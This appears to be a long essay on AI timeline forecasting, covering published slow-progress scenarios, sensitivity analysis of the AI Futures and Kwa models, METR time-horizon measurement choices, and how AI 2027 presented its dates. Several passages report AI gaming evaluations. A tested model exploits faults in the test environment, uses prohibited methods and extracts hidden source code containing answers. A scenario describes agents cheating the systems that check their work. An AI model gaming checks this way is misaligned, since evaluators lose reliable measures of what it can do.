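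Lifland and colleagues' later estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress implies a 2.4-fold speed-up in software progress if half of past progress came from compute. In Kwa's model, AI would need to do about 98% of research tasks to speed up software progress that much, or 92% with the highest weight he allows for labour. But METR found that AI was still mostly assisting Anthropic's researchers. Either Kwa's model underestimates the value of AI assistance, or the 1.7-fold estimate is too high.

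### How published scenarios define slow progress

Kwa's model assumes that compute keeps growing. Governments and research institutes have published scenarios that cover a wider range of outcomes, but their lowest cases describe quite different levels of capability.

#### The OECD and the International AI Safety Report

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, published by the OECD in February 2026, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues describe four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They consider all four plausible and assign no probabilities.

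In the stalled scenario, the best AI systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, although companies keep finding new uses for them. As a numerical illustration, the researchers doubled the length of the longest tasks that AI could complete with 50% success in 2025 and assumed no further improvement. This gives a horizon of about four hours for software tasks.

The slow scenario is roughly the reverse of the AI 2027 curve, because each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, the horizon after t months is

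H(t) = H₀ × (1 + 0.3t/D)^2.64,

where H₀ is the starting horizon and 2.64 is ln 2 / ln 1.3. Growth never stops, but it falls further and further behind an exponential. With a first doubling of seven months, five doublings take 63 months instead of 35. The published estimate for software tasks in mid-2030 is two days, apparently counting days as 24 hours.

The four-hour figure was out of date almost immediately. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in the same month as the OECD scenarios. Forecasters who assume that AI stays at today's level therefore have to date that scenario and update it when better models appear. The longer horizon doesn't disprove the rest of the stalled scenario, which also describes AI with poor memory and little ability to learn new skills.

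A complete stall is hard to defend as a prediction. Hobbs and colleagues expect some useful new algorithms by 2030, and think larger models would probably bring small improvements even if the returns were disappointing. The experts they interviewed mostly expected slower or continued progress, though some considered a stall plausible.

The stalled scenario also combines several possible causes, including technical limits, a lack of chips or data, falling investment and government policy, so it can't show the effect of any one of them. The cause would affect how long the stall lasted, since progress could resume soon after investors returned, whereas a fundamental technical limit might last until somebody invented a new approach.

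The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains the same four scenarios, again without probabilities. Its writers worked with the OECD to include them, so the two publications don't provide independent support for the range. The report does cite a pilot study in which participants estimated the chance that AI would make as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

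#### The Forecasting Research Institute

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, uses slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and it matches a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks of up to an hour. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The scenario describes what AI can do reliably and at no more than the cost of a human professional, even if few people use it.

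*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the survey's lowest option should describe stagnation or only modest improvement. It said that calling so much progress slow might lead respondents to expect more progress. One of the survey's designers replied that respondents choose the best match, so the slow option also covers anything slower. The designer added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

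The reply explains how to interpret the answers, but doesn't rule out the effect on respondents' expectations. It also means that the slow category combines a complete stall with fairly substantial progress, so a planner can't learn from the survey how likely a stall is.

Another problem is that the institute reported the answers as probabilities, when it had asked what percentage of its panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. A respondent who is certain that the panel will split 30% slow, 50% moderate and 20% rapid should answer 30% for slow, but that isn't the respondent's probability that the slow scenario will occur.

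The institute corrected its wording after criticism. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the corrected version, in which the average expert expects 28% of the panel to choose slow progress and 23% to choose rapid progress.

A later survey of 69 economists, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026), did report probabilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance of being the closest match in 2030 and the rapid scenario a 14% chance. If the three probabilities add up to 100%, that leaves 39% for the slow scenario.

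| Scenario set | Lowest case for 2030 | Number attached to the lowest case |
|---|---|---|
| OECD and International AI Safety Report | Capability stays close to its 2025 level | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | AI does about half of eight-hour freelance programming jobs | 28%, the expected share of the panel choosing it |
| Forecasting Research Institute, economists | Slow progress, with AI as a capable assistant | 39%, the remainder after the other two scenarios |

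The 28% and 39% shouldn't be used as probabilities for the OECD's stalled scenario, because they cover both slower outcomes and futures in which AI improves considerably.

#### Scenarios chosen for their usefulness

Other scenario sets also differ in what they include at the low end. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has a scenario called Slow Burn, in which progress slows and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In the Plateau scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a data shortage limits progress, AI agents learn to cheat the systems that check their work, and US investment stalls.

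The number of scenarios at each end of a set is not a measure of how likely those outcomes are. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI could make AI research at least three times as fast. These gave 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest.

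It also left out futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more for policy. This is a sensible way to choose scenarios for policymakers to discuss, but it would be a mistake to treat their average as a base case.

### The two directions of caution

Whether a planner should use a low or high scenario depends on which mistake they are trying to avoid. A security agency that wants to be conservative usually assumes high capability. A finance ministry that hopes AI will increase tax revenue should assume low capability and check whether it can still pay its bills if progress stalls.

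One government can need both forecasts at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this dilemma as a choice between underestimating new capabilities and overreacting to advances that may have little practical effect, and it recommends planning for several scenarios. Averaging the ministry's forecast with the agency's would leave both less protected.

Which assumptions are cautious also depends on the conclusion a forecaster wants to support. Kwa's exclusions push back his forecast for powerful AI, which strengthens his argument that it could arrive by the mid-2030s without the most disputed gains. Someone arguing that there is plenty of time to prepare would need to assume faster progress, and their conclusion would be more convincing if it still held.

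Late 2032 is a poor deadline for safety measures because it is a median from a model that leaves out several possible accelerations. An agency that used it would be assuming that those gains won't arrive. The model also leaves out a severe chip shortage, so automation could arrive too late for an investor who needs it by 2033.

Combining many cautious assumptions can make a scenario much more extreme than the forecaster intended. If three independent inputs each have a 10% chance of turning out at least as bad as the value the forecaster chooses, the chance that all three do is only 0.1%. A forecaster who wants a low case with a 10% chance of a result at least that bad should take it from the distribution of final results instead of setting every input to its own 10% value. That distribution should first be adjusted for the chance of obstacles that the model leaves out.

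## Measuring how much each assumption matters

Forecasters use sensitivity analysis to find out which assumptions cause a forecast's uncertainty, because a distribution of final results shows only how large that uncertainty is. They change a model's inputs and record how much the result changes. This helps them decide which capability gains need better evidence or a separate scenario, and which affect the result so little that a rough estimate is enough.

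### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to change one input, leave the others alone and run the model again. In METR's research note, Kwa reports that changing a single parameter of the AI Futures model can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before.

The width of that range depends on which values the forecaster allows. The 2049 date comes from setting the parameter to 1, which makes every doubling equally hard. Kokotajlo has pointed out that the model also accepts values above 1, which make each doubling harder than the last, so raising the value can make the date as late as anyone likes. The range therefore means little unless the forecaster has a reason for both ends.

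The US Government Accountability Office gives similar advice to people who estimate the cost of public projects. Its *Identifying Factors for the Sensitivity Analysis* tells them to document the source of each variation and rejects moving every input up and down by a subjective percentage. A uniform 10% change would be badly misleading in the AI Futures model. Lengthening the present doubling time by 10% delays a target by roughly a tenth of the remaining time, but raising the growth parameter by 10%, from 0.9 to 0.99, removes nearly all of the acceleration.

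The AI Futures Project published a basic sensitivity analysis and made the five most influential inputs the main sliders on the model's website. The ranking of inputs depends on which result is being forecast. According to Kwa, the date of the automated coder depends most on how strongly the time-horizon trend accelerates, the current doubling time, and the time horizon an automated coder needs. The time from there to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves, but six other inputs could each extend it beyond six and a half years.

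An input can rank highly because the result is sensitive to it or because its value is very uncertain. One of those six inputs is how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour. The model's 90% interval for it runs from 2 to 201 times, and Kwa attributes its influence mostly to that width. Better data could reduce such an input's influence without any change to the model's equations.

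Changing one input can also give a wrong impression of how that input affects the forecast. Kwa noticed that raising the growth parameter from 0.90 to 1.00 lengthened the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than 4, although the parameter was supposed to matter only before the automated coder. One of the model's developers replied with a test that delayed the automated coder by changing a different input. Raising the growth parameter to 0.99 put the automated coder in January 2040, and lengthening the present doubling time to 9.5 months put it in December 2039. Superintelligence followed four years and two months later in both cases. The growth parameter therefore seems to slow the later stage mainly by delaying its start until compute is growing more slowly.

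### Switching a gain off

Running the model without a gain also changes one input, but the result is more useful because it shows how much of the forecast depends on that gain. For example, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo switched off superexponential growth in time horizons, which he had included mainly for theoretical reasons.

| Kokotajlo's settings | Automated coder |
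|---|---|
| Accelerating trend | 2029 |
| Exponential trend, other inputs unchanged | 2034 |
| Exponential trend with a four-month doubling time | 2030 |

Including the acceleration in the forecast seems to make the date five years earlier. But a forecaster who rejects the acceleration and expects the fast recent trend to last gets a date only one year later than Kokotajlo's.

A forecaster can't simply add these effects together. On the exponential trend, the four-month doubling time brings the automated coder forward by four years. If it did the same on the accelerating trend, the automated coder would have arrived in 2025, a year that was almost over when Kokotajlo published these results on 30 December. The faster doubling time must therefore make less difference when the trend already accelerates, so a forecaster has to vary the two inputs together to learn how much each one matters.

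Kokotajlo also doubted that he should have left the other inputs unchanged. He thinks an exponential trend requires a different interpretation of time horizons, which could change the horizon an automated coder needs. The required horizon affects the forecast far more on an exponential trend than on one where each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the current horizon is one hour and the first doubling takes four months. Raising the requirement from 10 to 125 working years then adds about 15 months if the doubling time stays constant, but less than 3 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before.

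This probably helps explain why the same switch gives such different dates. Lifland's median requirement is 125 years and Kokotajlo's is lower. Other people who made the trend exponential got 2042 and 2049, apparently with different settings or a different version of the model. In the older AI 2027 model, the switch moved the forecast for the superhuman coder only from January 2027 to September 2028. How much superexponential growth matters depends on the forecaster's other assumptions.

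### Sampling all the inputs together

Monte Carlo analysis varies all the inputs at once. The forecaster gives each input a probability distribution, then runs the model thousands of times, drawing a new value from each distribution for every run. The model's probability of reaching a target by a given year is the share of runs that reach it by then.

Sampling can reveal effects that changing one assumption at a time misses completely. Suppose a target is 24 months away if AI can do research on its own and has enough chips for its experiments, and 48 months away otherwise. A forecaster who starts with neither assumption and tests each one separately sees no change, and might conclude that neither matters. But if each has an independent 50% chance of being true, about a quarter of the sampled runs reach the target in 24 months.

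Kwa combined the two approaches for his smaller model by changing each input in turn while sampling the others. One input, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Setting it to 0.9 moved the median date for 99% automation only to 2034. He concludes that the date would move past 2036 only if β were high and automation were slow. His figures suggest that very slow automation could move the date to 2036 by itself, but only near the top of the range he considers plausible.

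The draws also need to reflect how inputs are related. The AI Futures model includes an assumption that if AI improves quickly at coding, it will tend to improve quickly at research taste too. The share of runs with a runaway loop at least as strong as AI 2027's therefore rises from 17% overall to 35% among those in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Because the link between early arrival and a fast takeoff is partly built into the model, the sampling is not independent evidence for it. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is right, because if the automated coder arrives late, companies will have accumulated far more compute by then and takeoff might be extremely fast.

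Some combinations of inputs also contradict what people have already observed. Kwa argued that if AI made coding labour 1.6 times as productive at the start of 2026, then AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in his simplified framework. If it could do at most 20% a year earlier, he argued, automation was rising too steeply to fit the latest dates in the AI Futures model, and the automated coder should arrive before about 2045. Lifland replied that there was very little evidence about the present speed-up or its trend. I agree that this evidence can't establish a date, but it could still justify giving less weight to the slowest runs.

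#### Davidson's takeoff model

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* offers several of these methods for Tom Davidson's model. Its main Monte Carlo analysis uses 10,000 samples. Another analysis uses a more aggressive distribution for just one input, the amount of compute needed to automate all productive tasks with 2022 algorithms.

That requirement matters so much because experts' guesses about it differ widely. The model's best-guess preset was 10³⁶ operations, and Kokotajlo suggested that users try 3 × 10²⁹, more than 3 million times less. If effective compute grew 13-fold a year, the starting rate in Kwa's model, it would take almost six years to cover that difference. That time could be longer or shorter in the full model, because AI also speeds up research.

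Epoch AI also produced a report on the importance of each parameter, but it calls the underlying sensitivity analysis superficial. The rough calculation above shows that a reader should check the compute requirement before most other inputs, though it isn't enough to rank the rest.

### Splitting the variance

A Monte Carlo analysis shows how far the results spread but not which inputs spread them. To find that out, a forecaster can split the variance, which is the average squared distance of the results from their mean. The usual measure is the first-order index,

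Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y),

where Y is the result and X is one input. E[Y|X] is the average result for a given value of X while everything else varies. The index is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between those averages. It is also the share by which the variance would fall, on average, if somebody discovered the true value of X.

Suppose a target needs either 4 or 8 more doublings of the time horizon, each doubling takes either 4 or 6 months, and all four combinations are equally likely. The table shows how many months it takes to reach the target under each combination.

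| | 4-month doublings | 6-month doublings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 doublings needed | 16 | 24 | 20 |
| 8 doublings needed | 32 | 48 | 40 |
| Average | 24 | 36 | 30 |

The variance of the four results is 140. The row averages, 20 and 40, have a variance of 100, so the number of doublings has an index of 100/140, or 71%. The column averages have a variance of 36, so the doubling time has an index of 26%. The remaining 3% comes from the interaction between the two inputs, because a longer doubling time delays the target more when the target needs more doublings. A forecaster who could investigate only one input should choose the number of doublings.

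Interactions can be much larger. In the example of AI researchers and chips, each input has a first-order index of one third, and the remaining third of the variance comes from their interaction. A total-effect index includes an input's interactions, so it is two thirds for each. An input with a low first-order index can therefore be ignored only if its total-effect index is also low.

The index depends on how uncertain the forecaster thinks each input is, so an input with a fixed value always gets zero. A variance split would give compute growth in Kwa's model zero, because compute follows the same path in every run. That fixed path also affects how much other inputs matter. Kwa found that the relative weight of labour and compute in research hardly mattered, because both grow quickly in his model. It would probably matter much more if compute stopped growing.

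If some runs never reach the target, the arrival date has no mean and so no variance to split. A forecaster can instead choose a year and split the variance of a result that is 1 if a run reaches the target by then and 0 if it doesn't.

In its survey on AI's economic effects, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked for predictions about the US economy under each of its three scenarios. Using a variance decomposition, it found that experts' disagreement about the long run came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve.

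For example, if one expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance and another 30%, and both think it would add one percentage point to growth, their forecasts differ by 0.2 points. If both give it a 20% chance, but one expects no extra growth and the other expects four points, their forecasts differ by 0.8 points. The survey measured disagreement between people, not one forecaster's uncertainty, but its results suggest that better capability forecasts would settle only a small part of the economic dispute.

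### Choices in the measurements

Sensitivity analyses usually vary a model's assumptions and hold the data fixed. But time-horizon data also depend on choices that researchers could reasonably have made differently.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted a curve to each AI model's results. Its program had penalised steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR (2026), and generally raised the 80% horizons. At a doubling time of 129 days, a 20% cut in the starting horizon delays a forecast by about six weeks.

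Other choices have larger effects. The table shows how the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 changes under several alternatives METR tested. The delay is calculated assuming the doubling time stays at 129 days.

| Change | 50% horizon | Delay to a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours | 54 days |
| Adjust for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | 84 days |
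| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes | 95 days |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes | 151 days |

Counterintuitively, extra successes on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it stays above 50% for longer. Without those failures the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls while the 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours.

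The last row gives another reason to vary assumptions together. The two changes cause delays of 84 and 95 days separately, or 179 in total, but only 151 days when combined. METR warns against relying on the adjustment for task-length errors, which could plausibly range from nothing to a 60% cut. It considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. A factor of two would move the forecast by 129 days each way.

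These delays are small compared with the five years that the shape of the trend added to or subtracted from the forecast in Kokotajlo's model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June, is a more serious case. It often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column shows how long it would take to reach a working month of 167 hours, again assuming one doubling every 129 days.

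| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Days to a month-long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 501 |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 159 |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none published | already reached |

Changing only the scoring rule moves the forecast by well over a year. The interval for METR's usual rule excludes both of the other estimates, so a forecaster who sampled only from that interval would miss most of the uncertainty.

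None of the three rules for counting cheating is clearly right. A model that cheated might have solved the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting it as success measures the wrong skill, and discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models. Leaving Sol out of the trend, or showing the forecast under each rule, would be better than treating 11.3 hours as an ordinary data point.

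### Comparing models with different structures

All of these methods keep a model's equations fixed. Testing the equations requires building a different model, as the AI Futures Project did in December 2025. With Lifland's median parameters, the new model predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive about five years later than the AI 2027 model had predicted. The AI Futures Project divided the delay as follows.

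| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | about 1 year |
| Weaker research speed-ups before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Counting experimental compute as an input to research | about 1 year |

New data accounted for only a small part of the delay, about 0.6 years, because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the old median parameters predicted. The authors say that improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did.

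A breakdown like this can depend on the order in which the changes are made. In the earlier example, suppose a forecaster moves from 4 doublings of 4 months to 8 doublings of 6 months, which delays the target from month 16 to month 48. If the forecaster updates the number of doublings first, each change accounts for 16 months. If the forecaster updates the doubling time first, it accounts for 8 months and the number of doublings for 24. One solution is to average over the two orders, which attributes 12 months to the doubling time and 20 to the number of doublings. The AI Futures Project's figures are approximate anyway, so they are better for telling large effects from small ones than for measuring each effect precisely.

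The total delay also depends on which version of the old model is the starting point. The five-year figure is measured from the old superexponential case, because the new median case is also superexponential. Measured from the old exponential case, the delay is three and a quarter years.

The revision was large relative to the uncertainty within the new model, which gives only a 9% chance that the superhuman coder will arrive by the old model's median date. The same group made both models less than a year apart, so sampling inputs within either one understates how unsure a reader should be.

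Past data often can't show which model structure is better. METR's trend relates time horizons to calendar time, while the AI Futures model relates them to effective compute. Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared similar alternatives for 62 technologies. A rule that tied falling costs to cumulative production did only slightly better than one that tied them to time, because production usually grew exponentially too. For AI, the two kinds of model will give similar forecasts while compute keeps growing at its old rate and will diverge if that growth slows. A forecaster who expects a slowdown therefore has to choose between structures that past data hardly distinguish, or show both.

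### Gains that have no term in the model

Sampling can't reveal the effect of a gain or obstacle that the model leaves out, because that effect is zero in every run. The AI 2027 model had no term for experimental compute, so no number of runs could have revealed the year of delay that this input later added.

The variance split can make such a gap harder to notice, because the shares add up to 100% whether or not the model is complete. In the example with 4 or 8 doublings, the variance was 140. Suppose the forecaster has overlooked a possible chip shortage that has a 30% chance of delaying the target by 24 months, whatever the other inputs. Including it would add 0.3 × 0.7 × 24², or about 121, to the variance. The shortage would then account for 46% of the total variance, and the share due to the number of doublings would fall from 71% to 38%.

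The AI Futures model also leaves out the possibility that AI will automate chip design, chip production and much of the wider economy. In Lifland's simulations, superintelligence follows the automated coder within three years in 43% of cases. He raised this to 60% in his own forecast, partly because those forms of automation could speed up progress, an effect that no analysis of the simulations could have measured.

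Omissions can also make a model's probability that AI will arrive soon too high. Lifland thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall views were more uncertain than the model's results, and said he would probably need additional simple models that cover slower progress.

A forecaster can partly correct for this by adding a term for unnamed gains and obstacles. The forecaster has to estimate its size from evidence outside the model, such as past revisions. The December 2025 revision would justify an allowance of several years, but one revision is very little evidence, and the next could go in the opposite direction.

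## How forecasts report what they include

A forecaster may know that a model leaves out a chip shortage, or that one disputed assumption moves the date by five years, but readers learn this only if they find where the forecaster wrote it down. That could be the headline, the summary, a footnote, a table of parameters or the code. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave relevant information in all five places, but readers' impressions depended on how far they read.

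| Place | What a reader finds there |
|---|---|
| Title | The year 2027 |
| Front page | A scenario that represents the authors' "best guess" |
| First footnote | Kokotajlo's median has moved to 2028 |
| Parameter table in a supplement | A 40 to 45% probability of superexponential growth in time horizons |
| Code | Each doubling takes exactly 10% less time than the last |

A reader who saw only the front page could reasonably have thought that the authors gave the story even odds of happening by 2027. Very few people read the code, but Peter Johnson, the critic whose comments led to some of the May 2025 corrections, did. He posted a settings file from the model in which a range for the strength of the acceleration is marked as unused, and the fixed 10% appears a few lines below it.

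### The most likely year and the median

The group defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Starting in December 2022, Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival was 2027, and it was still 2027 when the group began its first draft in January 2024. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028, mainly because of the arguments behind one of the group's forecasting models.

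AI 2027 keeps its story in 2027, which its authors still thought was the most likely single year, and gives their later median in a footnote. They considered moving the whole story a year later, but the rewriting would have taken a lot of time and hardly changed the story's implications. Lifland's median was later still, at 2031.

Kokotajlo also mentioned 2028 in interviews, and he has said he didn't expect people to make such a big deal of the difference. On 22 November 2025, almost eight months after publication, the authors added a note to the front page "to prevent misunderstandings". They explained that they don't know exactly when AGI will arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians had been somewhat later.

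Lifland thinks it is fine to set a scenario in the most likely year if that year lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about the choice. Another defender compared the scenario to a project plan. The steps you list might add up to four months, even though you expect the project to take six because something unforeseen will go wrong. A scenario also lists specific events, so its dates tend to be early for the same reason. Others argued that people need warning of a serious risk even if it is less than 50% likely to arrive that soon.

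A critic in the same discussion found the choice a bit disingenuous, given medians of 2028 and 2031, and would have set the story in 2029 or 2030. The critic mainly worried that if 2027 passes without superhuman AI, many people in the general public will conclude that these forecasters are always wrong and may ignore the rest of the warning.

The comparison with a project plan is a good defence of the story but a poor one of the title, because someone who expects a project to take six months shouldn't tell a client it will take four. *AI 2027* also did worst on Lifland's condition of openness, because it relied on a footnote that only careful readers would notice. A subtitle giving the medians would have answered most of the criticism without any rewriting.

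In his AXRP interview, Lifland said the name was part of the reason readers focused on the date more than the authors expected. The authors had written two endings to avoid seeming too certain.

He also described a problem with building a story from likely events. If each month has a 3% chance of an extraordinary event, the most likely version of every month contains none, but the chance of at least one over two years is 52%. He thinks the forecast probably included too few surprises, although each one would have given critics another improbable detail to attack.

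### How newspapers reported the later forecast

The AI Futures model of December 2025 gave later dates. The Irish Examiner reported the change in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. The article contrasted 2027 with the new dates of the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence.

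The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a delay of about three years. 一色 (2026) put it at about four in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, published on the Japanese technology site @IT. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the original story, so comparing that date with the 2034 in 一色's title gives a delay of more than six years.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) criticizes the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror for comparing the old most likely year with the new model's prediction when every parameter is set to its median. This comparison made the change in the authors' views look larger than it was.

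The new dates weren't Kokotajlo's either. They came from Lifland's parameters, which the model's website showed by default because he was the first author. A note beside the graphs made this clear, but the same four newspapers still presented the results as the view of Kokotajlo, who is better known. The group has since made Kokotajlo's parameters the default.

The next table compares medians with medians and most likely years with most likely years. The medians come from the clarification, and Lifland gave the recent most likely years in his AXRP interview.

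| Forecast for AGI | April 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely year | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 |

The forecasts did move later, by one or two years on one measure and by roughly two and a half to three and a half years on the others. The authors accept some blame for the confusion because they hadn't reported their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. A journalist could find 2027 in one title and 2034 on a website much more easily than two comparable figures.

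Even correctly labelled medians can mislead people who subtract one from another. Lifland's medians for the automated coder and for AGI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only 1.25 years. The figures differ because the wait for the automated coder and the wait from there to AGI both have long tails. Suppose each of two independent steps has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking six. The median for each step is one year, but the chance that both take one year is only 36%, so the median for the two together is seven. Subtracting the first step's median from that total gives six years for the second step, when its median is one. A government that subtracted the published dates to see how long it would have between two milestones would get too long an answer.

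Readers can also misunderstand why a forecast changed. 一色 stressed power shortages, slow data-centre construction and limited chip supply as the model's new constraints. But in the authors' own breakdown, weaker research speed-ups caused about twice as much of the delay as slower growth in compute and staff.

### Two labels that misled readers

titotal's critique of the AI 2027 curve also raised problems with how the authors had described their model. They accepted that the case they called "exponential" still grew superexponentially once the model added research speed-ups from AI. A reader who doubted superexponential growth would naturally turn to that case, expecting a forecast without acceleration, and would get one that contained it under another name.

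Suppose a target is ten doublings away and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. With a constant doubling time, reaching the target takes 45 months. If AI gradually speeds up progress until the tenth doubling takes half as long as the first, it takes about 33 months. On an explicitly superexponential curve, with each doubling 10% shorter than the last, it takes 29 months. If the "exponential" case includes the AI speedup, a reader who chose it over the superexponential curve would get a forecast much closer to the curve they rejected than to a true exponential.

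Johnson also objected that the superexponential assumption largely determined the median but appeared only in a table. The assumption had this much influence because it applied to a large share of the simulated runs. If 45% of runs follow the accelerating curve and nearly all of them reach the target within four years, only about another 5% of runs have to reach it by then for the median to fall within four years, even if the rest take decades.

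Lifland replied that the authors had mentioned the assumption in an expandable box on the main page and hadn't meant to hide it, and that he was very open to making it more prominent. He was more hesitant about adding a disclaimer that the forecast relied on intuitive parameter choices, because he feared that readers outside the field would dismiss the forecast entirely. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning, and that he had been frustrated when other people's forecasts left out the same disclaimer. Omitting it is also risky, since readers who learn about the intuitive choices from a critic may trust the forecast less than if it had disclosed them.

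By August 2026 the group had changed its practice. Lifland and colleagues warned in the opening summary of that month's update that people disagree strongly about superexponential growth, and that this disagreement can lead to "vastly different predictions".

### From the model's output to the final forecast

A model's output and its author's opinion can differ by years, so a report that gives one date should make clear which it is. Lifland's version of the December 2025 model put the median for the automated coder in late 2030, while his all-things-considered forecast was mid-2032. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident of its arrival from 2062 to 2085.

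He gave two main reasons. The model assumes that training data improves as fast as algorithms do, and he thought a data shortage would probably cause some delay. The larger reason was that the model might contain mistakes nobody had found. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, when one of the group's models predicted the superhuman coder for December 2028 and he chose 2030. In December he wrote that 2030 now looked more right. The superhuman coder hadn't arrived by then, so he was judging the old adjustment by a newer model rather than by the outcome.

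Lifland adjusted the AGI median in the opposite direction, to about 1.5 years earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. Together, his two judgement-based adjustments reduced the gap between the medians for the automated coder and AGI from about 5.5 years in the model's output to 2.5 in his own forecast.

Kokotajlo added one year to his model's dates, moving the automated coder from 2029 to 2030 and the superhuman AI researcher from 2030 to 2031. He also widened the range, leaving a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. He moved the dates later because he suspected that the recent speed-up in time horizons would fade, and because he felt he should err toward later dates out of caution. He also had reasons to favor earlier dates, including an intuition that automated coding couldn't be more than five years away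 and some private information that suggested earlier dates.

Adjusting for an omitted factor is more honest than pretending it has no effect. Both forecasters also published the unadjusted output, so readers who disagree with their reasons for adjusting it can use that instead. The objection is that a forecaster can justify almost any date this way. Critics had suspected that the AI 2027 authors chose parameters to fit their intuitions, and an adjustment at the end is another point where intuition can affect the result. Outsiders cannot check Kokotajlo's private information, and nobody can list unknown mistakes.

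Judgement can be tested in principle, though. If forecasters always publish both the model's forecast and their adjusted one, others can eventually score the two against the same events. This will take years for AGI, but it could work much sooner for benchmark scores or time horizons. It would also help if forecasters stated how much each reason contributes to the adjustment. For instance, if Lifland attributed six months of his delay to a shortage of data, he could remove those six months if evidence showed there was no shortage.

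An adjustment made purely for caution is harder to defend, because no later evidence about the world could show that it was wrong.

Some forecasters also adjust towards other people's opinions. The Effective Altruism Forum page *broad timelines* gives probabilities fairly close to the forecaster's own view before any such adjustment, "to avoid deference cascades", as a footnote explains. If ten forecasters each move towards the average of the others, their agreement looks like ten pieces of evidence but amounts to fewer. For *broad timelines*, the adjustment would have made the range a bit wider and the median a bit later.

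### Conditions that readers lose

In their November 2026 update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The body of the update states this condition, but the title gives the year without it.

Seventeen days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects full automation much later. In his summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) wrote that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year". The summary left out the condition and used a higher milestone than the update's main forecast. The update gave only a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work, which is still short of superintelligence, would arrive before 2028.

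In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 "as a baseline scenario rather than a possibility". He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50%, and noted that the dates would be later if companies or governments acted together to limit progress.

The condition is also vague. Suppose companies agree to a two-month pause and the superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2028. The forecaster could call the pause substantial and say the forecast never applied, while a critic could call it trivial and say the forecast was wrong. To prevent this argument, a forecaster has to define the condition in advance, for example as "no law or agreement stops the largest training runs for more than three months". The forecaster should also state how likely the condition is to hold.

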